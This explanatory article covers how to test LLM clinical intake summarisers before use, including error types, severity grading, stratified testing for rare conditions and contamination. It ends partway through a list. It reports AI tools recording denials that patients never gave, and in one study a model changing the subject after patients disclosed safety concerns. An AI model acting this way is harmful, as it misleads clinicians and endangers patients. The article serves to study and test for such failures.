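# Testing clinical AI tools before use: rare conditions, unusual wording and multilingual patients

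## What these tools do, and what a test before use must show

An intake summariser is software that collects or receives a patient's account before a visit and writes a short summary for the clinician. Most of the tools discussed here run on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to text input. Some tools question the patient in a chat window, some work from recorded speech, and others condense a message the patient has already sent. They are appealing partly because visits are short. According to *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), routine primary care visits typically last 15 to 20 minutes in the United States, and often ten minutes or less in the United Kingdom and Japan.

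A clinician with ten minutes may read only the summary, so a symptom left out of it may never reach anyone who can act on it. Tools that do well on most patients can still fail people with a rare condition, people who describe their symptoms in an unusual way, and people who mix languages. The example from here on is an invented patient who belongs to all three groups.

### The patient and her message

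A 71-year-old woman has had a new headache and a sore scalp for two weeks. Her jaw hurts when she chews, and yesterday she briefly lost the sight in one eye. She has undiagnosed giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, particularly those at the side of the head. The NHS's *Temporal arteritis* (an older name for the disease) lists all her symptoms. The disease is uncommon. *An Unusual Case of Giant Cell Arteritis (GCA)* gives an incidence of 15 to 25 cases per 100,000 people over 50.

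Giant cell arteritis is also an emergency. The inflamed artery can close and cut off blood to the optic nerve, and the damage can become irreversible within hours, according to *A Systematic Approach to Managing Acute Visual Loss*. Khan and Khalid (2026), in *Jaw claudication without headache*, report that 8% to 19% of patients are left with permanent visual impairment. They describe an 82-year-old man who went to his GP with jaw pain on chewing. The GP suspected head or neck cancer. When the man's sight began to fail, he saw an optician and then went to an emergency department, which sent him home to wait for an eye appointment the next day. He woke up blind in both eyes. Steroids can prevent blindness if given early enough, so doctors start them before tests confirm the disease.

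The jaw pain and the lost vision are therefore red flags, meaning symptoms or facts that signal possible serious illness and should change how urgently someone sees the patient. The vision loss still matters, though it is easy to dismiss because it went away. Arthritis UK's *Giant cell arteritis (GCA)* explains that sight loss in this disease is usually temporary in its early stages, and the Royal United Hospitals Bath's *GCA referral guidance* recommends intravenous steroids for any new visual loss, "however transient".

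Here is her message in textbook English:

> I am 71 years old. For two weeks I have had a new headache at my right temple, and my scalp is tender when I brush my hair. I have pain in my jaw on chewing, which resolves with rest. I think it may be dental. Yesterday I had a transient loss of vision in my right eye. It lasted about five minutes and my sight then returned.

In everyday English, typed on a phone:

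> im 71, new headach by my right temple 2 wks now and my scalp is sore when i brush my hair. jaw gets achey when im eating, have to stop and rest then its ok, prob just my teeth. yesterday couldnt see out my rigth eye for 5 min or so but its come back

And in a mixture of Spanish and English:

> Tengo 71 años. I've had this new headache dos semanas ya, aquí en la sien derecha, y me duele el cuero cabelludo when I brush my hair. Me duele la mandíbula al masticar, I have to stop and rest y se me quita, I think it's my teeth. Ayer se me fue la vista del ojo derecho como cinco minutos, but it came back.

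All three contain the same facts, and a bilingual doctor would treat them the same way. The everyday version is close to how patients talk. *Jaw claudication and jaw stiffness in giant cell arteritis* (Lim, Dures and colleagues, 2023) re-examines interviews with 36 people who had the disease, 20 of whom reported jaw symptoms. These patients spoke of ache, cramp, stiffness and "lockjaw" rather than the textbook term "jaw claudication". Some blamed arthritis or old age, and one dentist suggested a cavity. The interviews took place in England and Australia, so they don't show how a Spanish speaker would describe the symptoms. The Vasculitis Foundation's *Arteritis de células gigantes (GCA)* (2024) and the American College of Rheumatology's *Arteritis de Células Gigantes* offer some Spanish wording, including the phrase "al masticar" (on chewing), but both are leaflets written for patients and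 don't record patients' own speech.

### The steps between patient and clinician

The message passes through up to seven steps, and a fact can disappear at any of them. The first is the patient's own account. She may leave out the five minutes of blindness because her sight came back, or because she has to enter one main problem on the form and picks the headache.

If she speaks instead of typing, software transcribes her words. It can mishear "jaw" as "job", and if her daughter is in the room, it also has to identify who is talking. The tool then translates the transcript if necessary. "Se me fue la vista" means roughly "my sight went", but Spanish speakers also use the phrase for feeling faint. A translation that takes the second meaning and drops "del ojo derecho" (of the right eye) describes a dizzy spell instead of a threat to the sight in one eye. Later steps usually can't detect the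 error because the text they receive is fluent English. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) describes the same problem in ambient scribes, related tools that draft a note from a recorded consultation. The final note reflects the combined errors of speech recognition, speaker attribution and summarisation, and Ekstrom proposes checking them in that order.

Many tools then ask questions, and the answers determine what they can summarise. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on patients whose first message was vague and misspelled. One patient wrote that they were throwing up and that it was maybe food poisoning, but did not mention that they had insulin-treated diabetes and had skipped a dose. Together with vomiting, these can mean a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. In one set of runs, a simulated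 patient gave out information only when asked. The models found out about the diabetes in one of three runs without added instructions, and in none of three when instructed to ask urgent questions first. Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, every model recognised the danger. The sample is too small to give a failure rate (four invented cases, one run for each combination of model and instructions), but it shows that a model can have the medical knowledge and still not ask the question needed to apply it.

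Next the tool chooses what to keep and writes the summary. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that a summary can be fluent and largely accurate but still change the clinical meaning. In *Beyond the Individual*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that notes written by single models often read well passage by passage, but the history, assessment and plan did not fit together. Their research system keeps taking the history until every required field has an entry or a mark that the patient could not supply one, and only then starts on a diagnosis. Marking gaps is also useful in a plain intake summary, because a blank could mean either that the patient does not have the symptom or that nobody asked.

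Some tools also triage patients, labelling them by how urgently they need care. If the software bases the label only on the summary, it cannot take into account anything the summary leaves out. For this patient, "routine" could mean an appointment in two weeks. Sarah Mackie led the development of a UK guideline on the disease. In the University of Leeds' *New guideline launched that could save giant cell arteritis patients*, she recommends that a specialist see such patients on the same working day if possible, and within three working days in all cases.

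The last step is for the clinician to read the tool's output, which does not always happen. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reported in 16 of the 60 returned surveys that they had no chance to look at the output before the visit. Clinicians who do read it may trust it too much. Ekstrom cites a study of prescribing software in which clinicians dropped a correct first judgement in about 5% of cases after the software gave wrong advice. She says it is still unknown whether a drafted summary has the same effect.

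### A good summary and a bad one

A good summary of any of the three messages would look something like this:

> 71-year-old woman. New headache at right temple for two weeks; scalp sore when brushing hair. Jaw pain on chewing, eases with rest (she thinks it is her teeth). Yesterday lost vision in right eye for about five minutes; sight has returned. Not asked: double vision, fever, weight loss, shoulder or hip stiffness. Suggested urgency: same day.

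And here is a bad one:

> A 71-year-old woman has had a new headache at her right temple for two weeks. Her scalp is tender when she brushes her hair. She thinks the problem may be dental. Suggested urgency: routine.

Everything in the second summary except the urgency label comes from the patient. It is tidy and brief, and a doctor who hadn't seen the original message would have little reason to doubt it. But it leaves out the two facts that should have got her seen today. It includes her guess about her teeth without the jaw pain that prompted it, so the reader thinks of a dental problem.

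Each of the two missing facts is an omission, meaning a clinically relevant fact that the patient stated but the output left out. If she never mentioned her eye and the tool never asked, the fault lies in the questioning, and testers need to count it separately. A checking process can easily ignore omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) includes the instructions for one automated checker of clinical notes, which prohibited flagging missing information as an error.

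The opposite mistake is an unsupported statement, often called a hallucination, which appears in the output but has no basis in the patient's account. If the bad summary had also included "no recent injury", that would be an unsupported statement, because she never said whether she had been injured.

Recall is the share of the cases or facts a tool should catch that it does catch. The patient reported four symptoms and the bad summary includes two of them, so its recall is 50%. A summary that kept the jaw and eye symptoms but left out the headache and scalp symptoms would also score 50%, and would be far safer. Testers therefore have to rank errors by the harm they can do, as well as count them.

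### Intended use

Testers cannot judge any of this without knowing the tool's intended use, a statement of who will use it, for which patients, in what setting and for what decision. In the running example, a clinic might write: "Adults who have requested a primary care appointment will send a message in English, Spanish or both. The tool will summarize the message and suggest an urgency. Within an hour, a nurse will read the summary alongside the original message and decide when the patient comes in."

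Under that arrangement, leaving out the vision loss is a serious error, but the nurse has a fair chance of catching it because the patient's own words are on the same screen. That chance is smaller if the nurse can't see the original message. If there is no nurse and the appointment is booked automatically from the label, the doctor who might ask about her eyes won't see her for two weeks.

Now suppose the same model gives advice directly to the patient. It overlooks the eye, suggests a painkiller and a dental check-up, and she closes the app feeling reassured. Nobody else checks the advice, and she is the person least able to spot the mistake because she already believed it was her teeth. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* cites a physician-led test by Draelos and colleagues of four public chatbots on 222 patient questions, in which 5% to 13%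 of the answers, depending on the chatbot, could have harmed someone who followed them. A developer with good evidence for a summary that a nurse checks has very little evidence for advice that a patient follows alone, even if the software is the same.

### Testing the model, the product and the clinic

Testing the model alone is easiest. Testers type cases straight into the LLM and grade its responses, and they can run thousands of cases this way. If the model leaves out the jaw pain when given a clean typed message, they have found an important failure with little effort.

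But patients use a whole product, which includes the speech recogniser, the translator, the form, the urgency rule and the developer's hidden instructions to the model. Those instructions matter a good deal. In a second set of runs by Hua and colleagues, with fixed patient messages, the models without instructions gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions in 9 of 12 first replies. With a short set of instructions added, the same models did so in none of 12. Testing the model alone can therefore make the product look better or worse than it is, and a later change to the instructions or the model can undo a good result.

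Results also depend on the people using the tool. Hua and colleagues cite a randomised study by Bean and colleagues of 1,298 members of the public. The models working alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%. A test of the product in its clinic has to include the patients who will use it and the staff who will read its output, working in the time they will have for it.

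Even a large study with real users answers only some of this. Tan and colleagues analysed 866 conversations in which adults prepared for a doctor's visit with Google's chatbots. Clinicians judged a sample of the conversations and patients rated their own experience. The two sets of ratings were not significantly correlated, so neither could replace the other. The clinicians saw only the conversations, so they could notice that the chatbot had failed to ask about eyesight but could not find out what the patient would have answered. Every participant was an English speaker with an Android phone, so the study did not cover people like the person who wrote the third message.

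### What an average score hides

Suppose testers assemble 1,000 messages, each containing one red flag, and the tool catches 980 of them, a recall of 98%. Ten of the messages are from bilingual patients who mix Spanish and English, and the tool misses the red flag in all ten. Testers can't see this from the overall score. If the developer then fixes five of the other ten misses, recall rises to 98.5%, but the tool still misses every red flag in the bilingual patients' messages.

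Testers have to find rare cases or write them, because collecting more ordinary messages does not solve the problem. At the incidence given above, a clinic with 10,000 patients over 50 would expect about two new cases of giant cell arteritis a year. A random sample of its messages will probably contain none, and will very rarely contain one in mixed Spanish and English.

Testers then have to report the results for each group of cases separately. A group of test cases that testers sample and report on its own is a stratum (plural strata). Rare conditions could be one stratum, messages with heavy typing errors another, and Spanish-English messages a third. Each stratum needs enough cases to support a claim about it, and that claim does not carry over to the other strata. Published evaluations seldom report results this way. None of the six real-world studies of ambient scribes that Ekstrom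 examined reported results by the patient's language.

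## Which errors harm patients

The most obvious error in a summary of the 71-year-old's case is leaving out her lost vision, but other errors can also mislead her doctor, and testers can't look equally hard for all of them. How much an error matters depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the error occurs, and whether the reader can notice it.

### How a summary goes wrong

The table gives an example of each error. In some rows, the patient also answered a few follow-up questions, or her daughter was with her during a spoken intake.

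| Error | Patient's account | Line in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted red flag | Lost the sight in her right eye for five minutes | Nothing about her eyes |
| Unsupported denial | Did not mention her eyes, and nobody asked | "No visual symptoms" |
| Odd detail rewritten as a common complaint | Jaw aches when she eats, so she has to stop and rest | "Toothache" |
| Lost negation | Has never had migraines | "History of migraine" |
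| Wrong timing | New headache for two weeks | "Headaches for two years" |
| Wrong side | Right eye | "Left eye" |
| Wrong dose | Takes two paracetamol tablets four times a day | "One paracetamol tablet four times a day" |
| Wrong speaker | Her daughter gets headaches when stressed | "Gets headaches when stressed" |
| False reassurance | All four symptoms | "Probably dental. Suggested urgency: routine" |
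| Over-escalation | Needs to see a doctor the same day | "Suggested urgency: call an ambulance now" |

An unsupported denial is a statement that the patient does not have a symptom when she never said so. An interpreter can also introduce one by turning a vague answer into a plain "no". False reassurance leads to under-triage, which means rating a case as less urgent than it is, while over-escalation means rating it as more urgent.

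Several of the small errors in the table would harm her in the same way. A headache at 71 is worrying when it is new. An error that added a history of migraine, two years of headaches, or headaches under stress would give the doctor a harmless explanation and a reason to stop looking.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found most of these errors in products already on sale. They ran 142 consultations, none involving a real patient, through three commercial ambient scribes and collected 565 notes. One language model flagged possible errors. Two models then reviewed them, with instructions to reject any they could reasonably dispute, and a third settled disagreements. In 31% of the notes, at least one error passed this review. In one consultation, the patient reported inflamed knees and the doctor found them red and swollen, but the note recorded no swelling or redness.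 Another note attributed a grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother. A third halved a paracetamol dose. In a fourth consultation, the doctor said sudden weight gain was a reason to seek urgent help, but the note listed it as a reason to book a routine appointment.

Errors that replace an unusual detail with a more ordinary one are harder to count. Fox and colleagues sort errors into thirteen categories, none of which covers this kind. Someone checking "toothache" against "jaw gets achey when im eating" could easily accept it as a fair paraphrase. But it leaves out what matters to a doctor, which is that the pain comes with chewing and stops with rest, unlike a toothache.

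### How often errors occur, and how serious they are

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed manual count of errors. The researchers had GPT-4, now an old model, write 450 notes from transcripts of mock consultations, using 18 set-ups. Two doctors from a group of 50 compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The researchers classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

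| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% against 17%). But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. There were roughly two major omissions for every three notes, and one major hallucination for every five. More than half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem, which is the main thing an intake summary has to convey.

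These totals combine very different set-ups, so they don't describe any one product. The best set-up produced no major omissions and two major hallucinations in 25 notes. Another, in which the model first broke the transcript into a list of facts, produced 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations, compared with 24 and 4 for a set-up that wrote the note directly. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product they were improving, so an independent repeat would be useful.

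Two older studies used real hospital records and graded the harm each error could do. Their models are out of date, so their error rates are mostly of historical interest, but the grading is still useful. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4's summaries of doctors' notes from 100 randomly chosen visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. Reviewers found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries and clinically relevant omissions in 47%. Only 33% had no errors.

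A senior emergency physician then scored each error from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). The average was only 0.57. Omissions scored higher (0.67) than hallucinations (0.42), the reverse of the ranking by Asgari and colleagues. One reason for caution is that 15 of the hallucinations were guesses at words the hospital had removed to protect privacy, which would not happen in a clinic.

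The average also hides the most serious errors. Three scored 4 or higher, meaning they could cause permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke response, and another left out the measured pressure inside a patient's eye. In the third, which received the study's highest score of 6, the model wrote that the patient had vertigo "likely due to a stroke" when the diagnosis was migraine.

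The other study, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), had three emergency physicians rate notes for 50 patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. They rated the notes as if nobody would edit them. In 13 of the 150 ratings (8.7%), missing information in the model-generated notes received the second-worst score on a five-point safety scale. No hallucination scored that badly, and neither did missing information in the physician-written notes.

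In most counts, omissions are the more common error. Ontario tested scribes from 20 approved vendors on two simulated conversations, according to *Doctors Are Using AI Notes That Sometimes Make Sh\*t Up* (2026), an account by the political blog Crooks and Liars of a report by the province's auditor general. Seventeen missed key details about mental health, 12 recorded something incorrectly and nine invented information. According to *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, the details most likely to be omitted also include the symptoms patients report, their social circumstances and normal findings.

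Fox and colleagues are the exception, as omissions made up only 23% of their confirmed errors, against 54% to 86% in the earlier audits they compared. They attribute the gap to their strict review, because a reviewer can almost always argue that a missing fact was not important enough to include. To test the effect of the review standard, they gave one of the reviewing models more lenient instructions about what to count as an error in a sample of 115 notes. The share of these same notes found to have at least one error rose from 28% to 97%. An error rate therefore means little unless the developer also explains how reviewers decided what to count. A review of 30 summarisation studies by Bednarczyk and colleagues, cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, found hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 studies analysed the risk to patients.

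Clinicians make these errors too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, reviewers found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries, and 12 inaccuracies and one significant omission in the clinicians'. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript, the clinicians made slightly more unsupported statements but fewer omissions than the model. A clinic choosing a tool needs to know whether it makes more dangerous errors than the current way of working, but few studies compare the two.

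### Errors in real clinics

Wrong summaries have already reached patients' records. In London in 2025, a healthy man in his twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?*, a secondary account of the case, traces the letter to a summary by Annie, a tool made by Anima Health. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary left this out and wrongly listed type 2 diabetes, probable angina and a set of medications with doses. It also named a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". A staff member had noticed problems in the draft but got distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. A nurse found the error at a routine blood test the day after the letter arrived.

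In August 2026 Healthwatch England, which represents NHS patients, published more cases. In one, an MRI report stated "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, but the AI tool recorded that the patient had demyelination (Digital Trends, *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk*). Other tools confused drugs with similar names or left out instructions for repeat prescriptions. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 scribes are in use and none is regulated as a medical device. The same month, *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) described a patient who found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter.

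These cases show that serious errors get past the people meant to check them, but not how often this happens or that an AI summary has injured anyone.

Incident reports also tend to undercount omissions. Most reports involve something false that a person recognised as false, as the man in London did when he knew he didn't have diabetes. Omissions can come to light too, as the missing prescription instructions did, but usually only when the patient is expecting the missing item. If the 71-year-old's summary omits her vision loss, she gets a routine appointment and has no reason to complain. If she then goes blind, her family may well blame the disease.

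### Whether the reader can notice

People who worry most about omissions argue that a reader can't detect them from the summary alone. The reader can see a false sentence and question it, but a fluent summary with a fact missing looks the same as a complete one.

Doctors do notice omissions when they review AI summaries and draft notes. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing information more often than hallucinations. Fox and colleagues cite a pilot by Taylor and colleagues in which physicians reviewed 356 AI drafts of their own notes and found accidental omissions in 18%.

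But those readers had something to compare the summary with. Taylor's physicians had been in the room with the patient, and the ten physicians could check the charts. A doctor reading an intake summary has not met the patient yet and, if the original message isn't on the screen, has only general medical knowledge to compare the summary with. That knowledge might prompt the doctor to ask a 71-year-old with a new headache about her eyesight, but it could not show that she had already answered the question. The argument about omissions is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it fits intake summaries well. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that language models also detect additions far better than omissions, so automatic checks don't solve the problem.

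A summary can include every symptom and still omit how they are connected. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, a paper on eye clinics, warns that a model can miss the link between two conditions. For this patient, a summary could list the headache under "neurological", the jaw under "dental" and the eye under "vision". The doctor would have to put them back together to suspect giant cell arteritis.

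False statements can be just as hard to spot as omissions. A false "no visual symptoms" looks exactly like the thousands of true denials a doctor reads every year, whereas "Health City" is an obvious mistake, and a summary that mentions the left eye in one line and the right eye in another at least contradicts itself. A false denial is also worse than an omission in one respect, because a careful doctor may still ask about the patient's eyes if the summary doesn't mention them, but will probably assume that someone has already asked if it contains a denial.

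For the same symptom, each unsupported denial is probably more dangerous than each omission, but omissions seem to be more common. Both belong at the top of a tester's list when they involve a red flag. Errors that supply a harmless explanation, such as the toothache, the history of migraine or the daughter's stress headaches, come next because they give the doctor a plausible but wrong picture.

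Over-escalation usually does less harm to the individual patient, because the clinician who sees them can correct it. Testers should still count it, because an unnecessary ambulance frightens the patient and ties up a crew that someone else may need. If the tool marks 30 of every 100 ordinary headaches as emergencies, nurses will soon learn to ignore the label, even when it is right.

Even an error that someone notices can end up in the record, as happened in London. Checking also takes time. A psychotherapist quoted in HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) said that he and his colleagues end up correcting the notes their software writes. It is still unknown how many errors such checks catch, and Fox and colleagues say their audit did not measure this.

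### Guesses that are usually right

Unsupported denials often begin as reasonable guesses. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with psychiatrists and psychologists. The model conducted ten text interviews and the clinicians conducted six, covering two simulated patients. A form then covered ten facts, such as whether the patient had a job, had children or used cannabis, and allowed the answer "unclear or not addressed".

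Some answers concerned topics that nobody had raised in the interview. The model inferred 21 such answers in 37 opportunities, and the clinicians inferred 5 in 18. Per session, the model did this 2.5 times as often. Every inferred answer was negative, such as no children or no cannabis use. About 95% of the model's inferred answers were correct, as were all of the clinicians'.

These figures are rough because there were so few sessions. The model did better than the clinicians at drawing out facts that were true of the patients, with 22 of 25 against 7 of 18. But in six of its ten sessions, the patient disclosed something relevant to their safety and the model changed the subject without acknowledging it.

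An accuracy of 95% doesn't show which patients make up the other 5%. Suppose 10,000 people write to a clinic about headaches, and ten of them have briefly lost vision in one eye but don't mention it. The tool never asks about eyesight and writes "no visual symptoms" for everyone.

| | Patients | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vision loss | 9,990 | 9,990 | 0 |
| Unmentioned vision loss | 10 | 0 | 10 |
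| All | 10,000 | 9,990 (99.9%) | 10 |

If one patient in 1,000 has lost vision, a tool that always guesses "no vision loss" is right 99.9% of the time. Its recall for vision loss is zero, because it misses every patient who has lost vision, and these are the patients it could harm. If only one patient in 10,000 had lost vision, the tool's accuracy would rise to 99.99%, and it would still miss that patient. Accuracy rises as the symptom becomes rarer, and clinicians who keep finding the tool correct will have less and less reason to check it.

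Guessing "no visual symptoms" is worst for someone like the patient in our example. The guess may usually be right for the average person with a headache, but she is 71, her scalp is sore and her jaw hurts when she chews. Those symptoms make an eye problem much more likely. A doctor who recognised the pattern would ask about her sight at once, because it is the most important question, but the tool assumed an answer based on people unlike her.

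The inferred answers in the psychiatric study mostly concerned everyday background, so the study does not show that models deny red flags at the same rate. It does show that models infer answers, and testers should check for this. They can write cases in which the patient never mentions an important symptom, and fail any output that records it as absent rather than "not asked". Asgari and colleagues similarly revised their instructions to GPT-4, telling it to mark a problem's status as unknown if the transcript didn't mention it. Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10 across 25 notes, though the revision changed other instructions too.

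### Grading two errors

Testers can grade each error by severity and likelihood to decide which to fix first. Asgari and colleagues adapted a method from medical device safety, with five levels on each scale. The severity levels are minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic. Death or permanent life-changing incapacity is major if it affects one patient and catastrophic if it affects several. Likelihood depends on how often the error appears in the outputs, and its levels are very low (below 1%), low (1% to about 10%), medium (10% to 60%), high (60% to 90%) and very high (above 90%).

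Suppose testers write 50 versions of the 71-year-old's message and run them through the tool. The tool leaves out the vision loss in three summaries and puts the headache at the left temple in ten. A simple way to combine the scales is to number the levels of each from 1 to 5 and multiply the numbers.

| | Vision loss left out | Headache on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| Worst realistic harm | Permanent blindness | Brief confusion until the doctor asks where it hurts |
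| Severity | Major (4) | Minor (1) |
| Frequency in the test | 3 of 50 (6%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Likelihood | Low (2) | Medium (3) |
| Score | 8 | 3 |

The vision loss ranks first, even though the tool makes the other error more than three times as often. Both scores would go into the hazard log, a table of the ways a product could harm patients, which the clinic uses to decide whether to deploy the tool.

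The 6% is the chance that the summary leaves out the vision loss, not the chance that the patient goes blind. If a nurse reads the original message alongside the summary and catches nine of every ten such omissions, the chance that an omission occurs and goes unnoticed is 0.6%. This lowers the likelihood rating to very low and the score to 4. If the clinic later removes the original message from the nurse's screen, the score goes back to 8, even though the software is the same. The clinic would have to test the assumption that the nurse catches nine in ten omissions.

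Multiplying severity by likelihood can also rank a trivial error above a dangerous one. A clumsy phrase that appears in every summary would score 5 (minor severity, very high likelihood), while an error that could blind someone would score 4 after the nurse's check lowers its score. Testers should therefore review every error of major severity individually, whatever its score.

The grade also depends on whose patients the testers consider. The clinic described earlier sees two new cases of giant cell arteritis a year. Even if both patients had lost vision and sent messages like hers, a 6% omission rate would affect one such patient about every eight years, which would seem negligible among all the clinic's messages. But a developer that sells the tool to 1,000 such clinics should expect about 120 of these omissions a year, so it would have to grade the same error as catastrophic.

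## Testing with rare conditions

In the European Union, a disease counts as rare if fewer than 5 in 10,000 people have it, according to the European Medicines Agency's leaflet *Orphan medicines in the EU*. In the United States, it must affect fewer than 200,000 people nationwide, a threshold the National Academies trace to a 1984 amendment to the Orphan Drug Act. That is roughly 6 in 10,000 in a population of about 340 million. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, points out that a fixed number becomes stricter as the population grows.

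Governments wrote these rules to encourage companies to develop medicines, and the rules are a poor guide to which conditions a tool will be used on in a clinic. EUPATI's *Rare disease*, an explainer from a patient education body, notes that a disease can be rare in one place or group of people and common in another. Giant cell arteritis is close to an example. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 people over 50 develop it each year, and each counts as having it for three years. Then about 6 in 10,000 people over 50 have it at any time, which is above the European threshold. If 40% of the population is over 50, the figure for everyone is 2.4 in 10,000, which is below it. A tester needs to know how common the disease is among the tool's own users.

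No test can cover every rare disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at over 7,000. Testers therefore have to choose cases by how a tool is likely to fail.

### What the cases should target

A tool may fail on a rare disease because its symptoms hardly appear in the text the model learned from. It may fail on a common disease that presents unusually, such as a heart attack felt only as an aching jaw, because nearly all the heart attacks in that text involve chest pain. It may also fail on a rare but dangerous cause of a common complaint, because almost every other patient with that complaint has something harmless. A test needs a separate group of cases, or stratum, for each of these three situations.

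Our 71-year-old patient has a rare disease that is also a dangerous cause of a common complaint, headache. Most published tests choose diseases only for their rarity. These are mostly genetic diseases, which EUPATI says usually appear in childhood, so the cases tested are very different from an older woman with a headache.

They also ask the model to name the disease, which an intake summariser doesn't need to do. The summariser only has to keep the detail that points to the disease (here, that chewing brings on the jaw pain) so that a doctor can consider that diagnosis. Testers should score the tool on whether it keeps that detail, whatever diagnosis it suggests.

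A tool that names the right disease may still have missed necessary questions or clinical actions. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a benchmark that checks all three, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 87.4%. Only 28.8% and 24.3% of their attempts, respectively, combined the right diagnosis with every required question and action. These scores don't separate rare diseases from common ones.

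### Where the cases come from

Published case reports are the easiest source of test cases. The doctor writing the report already knows the diagnosis, so the report tends to include the findings that point to it and leave out much of what doesn't, which makes the test easier. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, used 5,213 patients with genetic diseases from 726 publications, with an average of 16 findings each. The best language model included the right disease in its top ten for 36.8% of them. In an earlier study that Reese and colleagues cite, which used 63 textbook-like descriptions with two to five typical features each, the figure was 81% to 89%. Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, tested 4,917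 cases across ten languages.

Hospital records are messier and closer to real patients, but clinicians often wrote them after the test results came back, and some name the disease. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, cut each record off just before the first mention of the diagnosis. The remaining text can still reveal the diagnosis, for example if it includes an order for a test used only for that disease. Records also leave out the patients a safety test most needs, those whose disease nobody ever recognised.

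Specialist registries and referral networks collect patients whom other doctors have struggled to diagnose. Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025) used one in the United States for *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, and warn that its information may be less complete and less structured than in cases prepared by experts. Such information is realistic, but people with rare diseases wait four to eight years on average for a diagnosis, and by then many consultations have shaped how they tell their story. Our patient has been waiting only two weeks, so there has been less time for consultations to shape her account.

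Clinicians can write test cases that start where an intake tool starts, with the patient's first message. But they know the diseases so well that their cases can be too typical. A rheumatologist asked to write a patient with giant cell arteritis will tend to include every textbook symptom, in the right order. It helps to borrow phrases from real interviews and to show the draft to a second clinician who doesn't know the intended disease, to see if the diagnosis is too obvious.

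Synthetic cases are the cheapest. Chen, Zhou and colleagues generated 104,666 of them to train a model called RaDaR, starting from Orphanet, a European database that lists rare diseases and how often each symptom occurs in them. For giant cell arteritis, their recipe would run roughly as follows:

1. Pick up to three frequent symptoms, such as headache and jaw pain on chewing.
2. Add other symptoms at random, with common ones more likely to get in.
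3. Replace a few with vaguer terms, so that "loss of vision" might become "eye problem".
4. Swap in a few symptoms from diseases that resemble it.
5. Drop some symptoms if the list is long, because real records have gaps.
6. Have a language model (they used GPT-4o) write the case without telling it the disease, so that it doesn't fall back on the textbook picture.
7. Tell it the disease and have it correct anything unreasonable.

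A smaller model trained only on synthetic cases scored 39.1%, about the same as one trained only on real case reports (37.6%). That makes synthetic cases useful for training, but a fair test must meet a higher standard. A synthetic case can contain only what the database lists, and nearly 2,000 rare diseases were missing from RaDaR's training data because nobody had recorded enough about them. Synthetic cases also read like clinical notes, so testers would still have to rewrite them as something a patient might type, preferably without using the model they are about to test.

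### Contamination

A test is contaminated if its cases, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. The model may then reproduce a memorized diagnosis instead of working it out from the case, and its score won't hold for new patients.

Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 15 studies that contributed 19 results, and rated 18 of the results at high risk of contamination. The exception used case reports published after 2022, on which models working without outside help put the right disease first in 16% to 20% of cases. On RareBench, an older public collection with a similar share of extremely rare diseases, the best such models did so in 32% to 46%. Contamination could explain the gap, but so could the make-up of the newer set, in which almost every case was a different disease.

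Testers have several ways to check:

- They can compare the date of each case with the date when the model's training data ends, and repeat the comparison whenever the developer updates the model.
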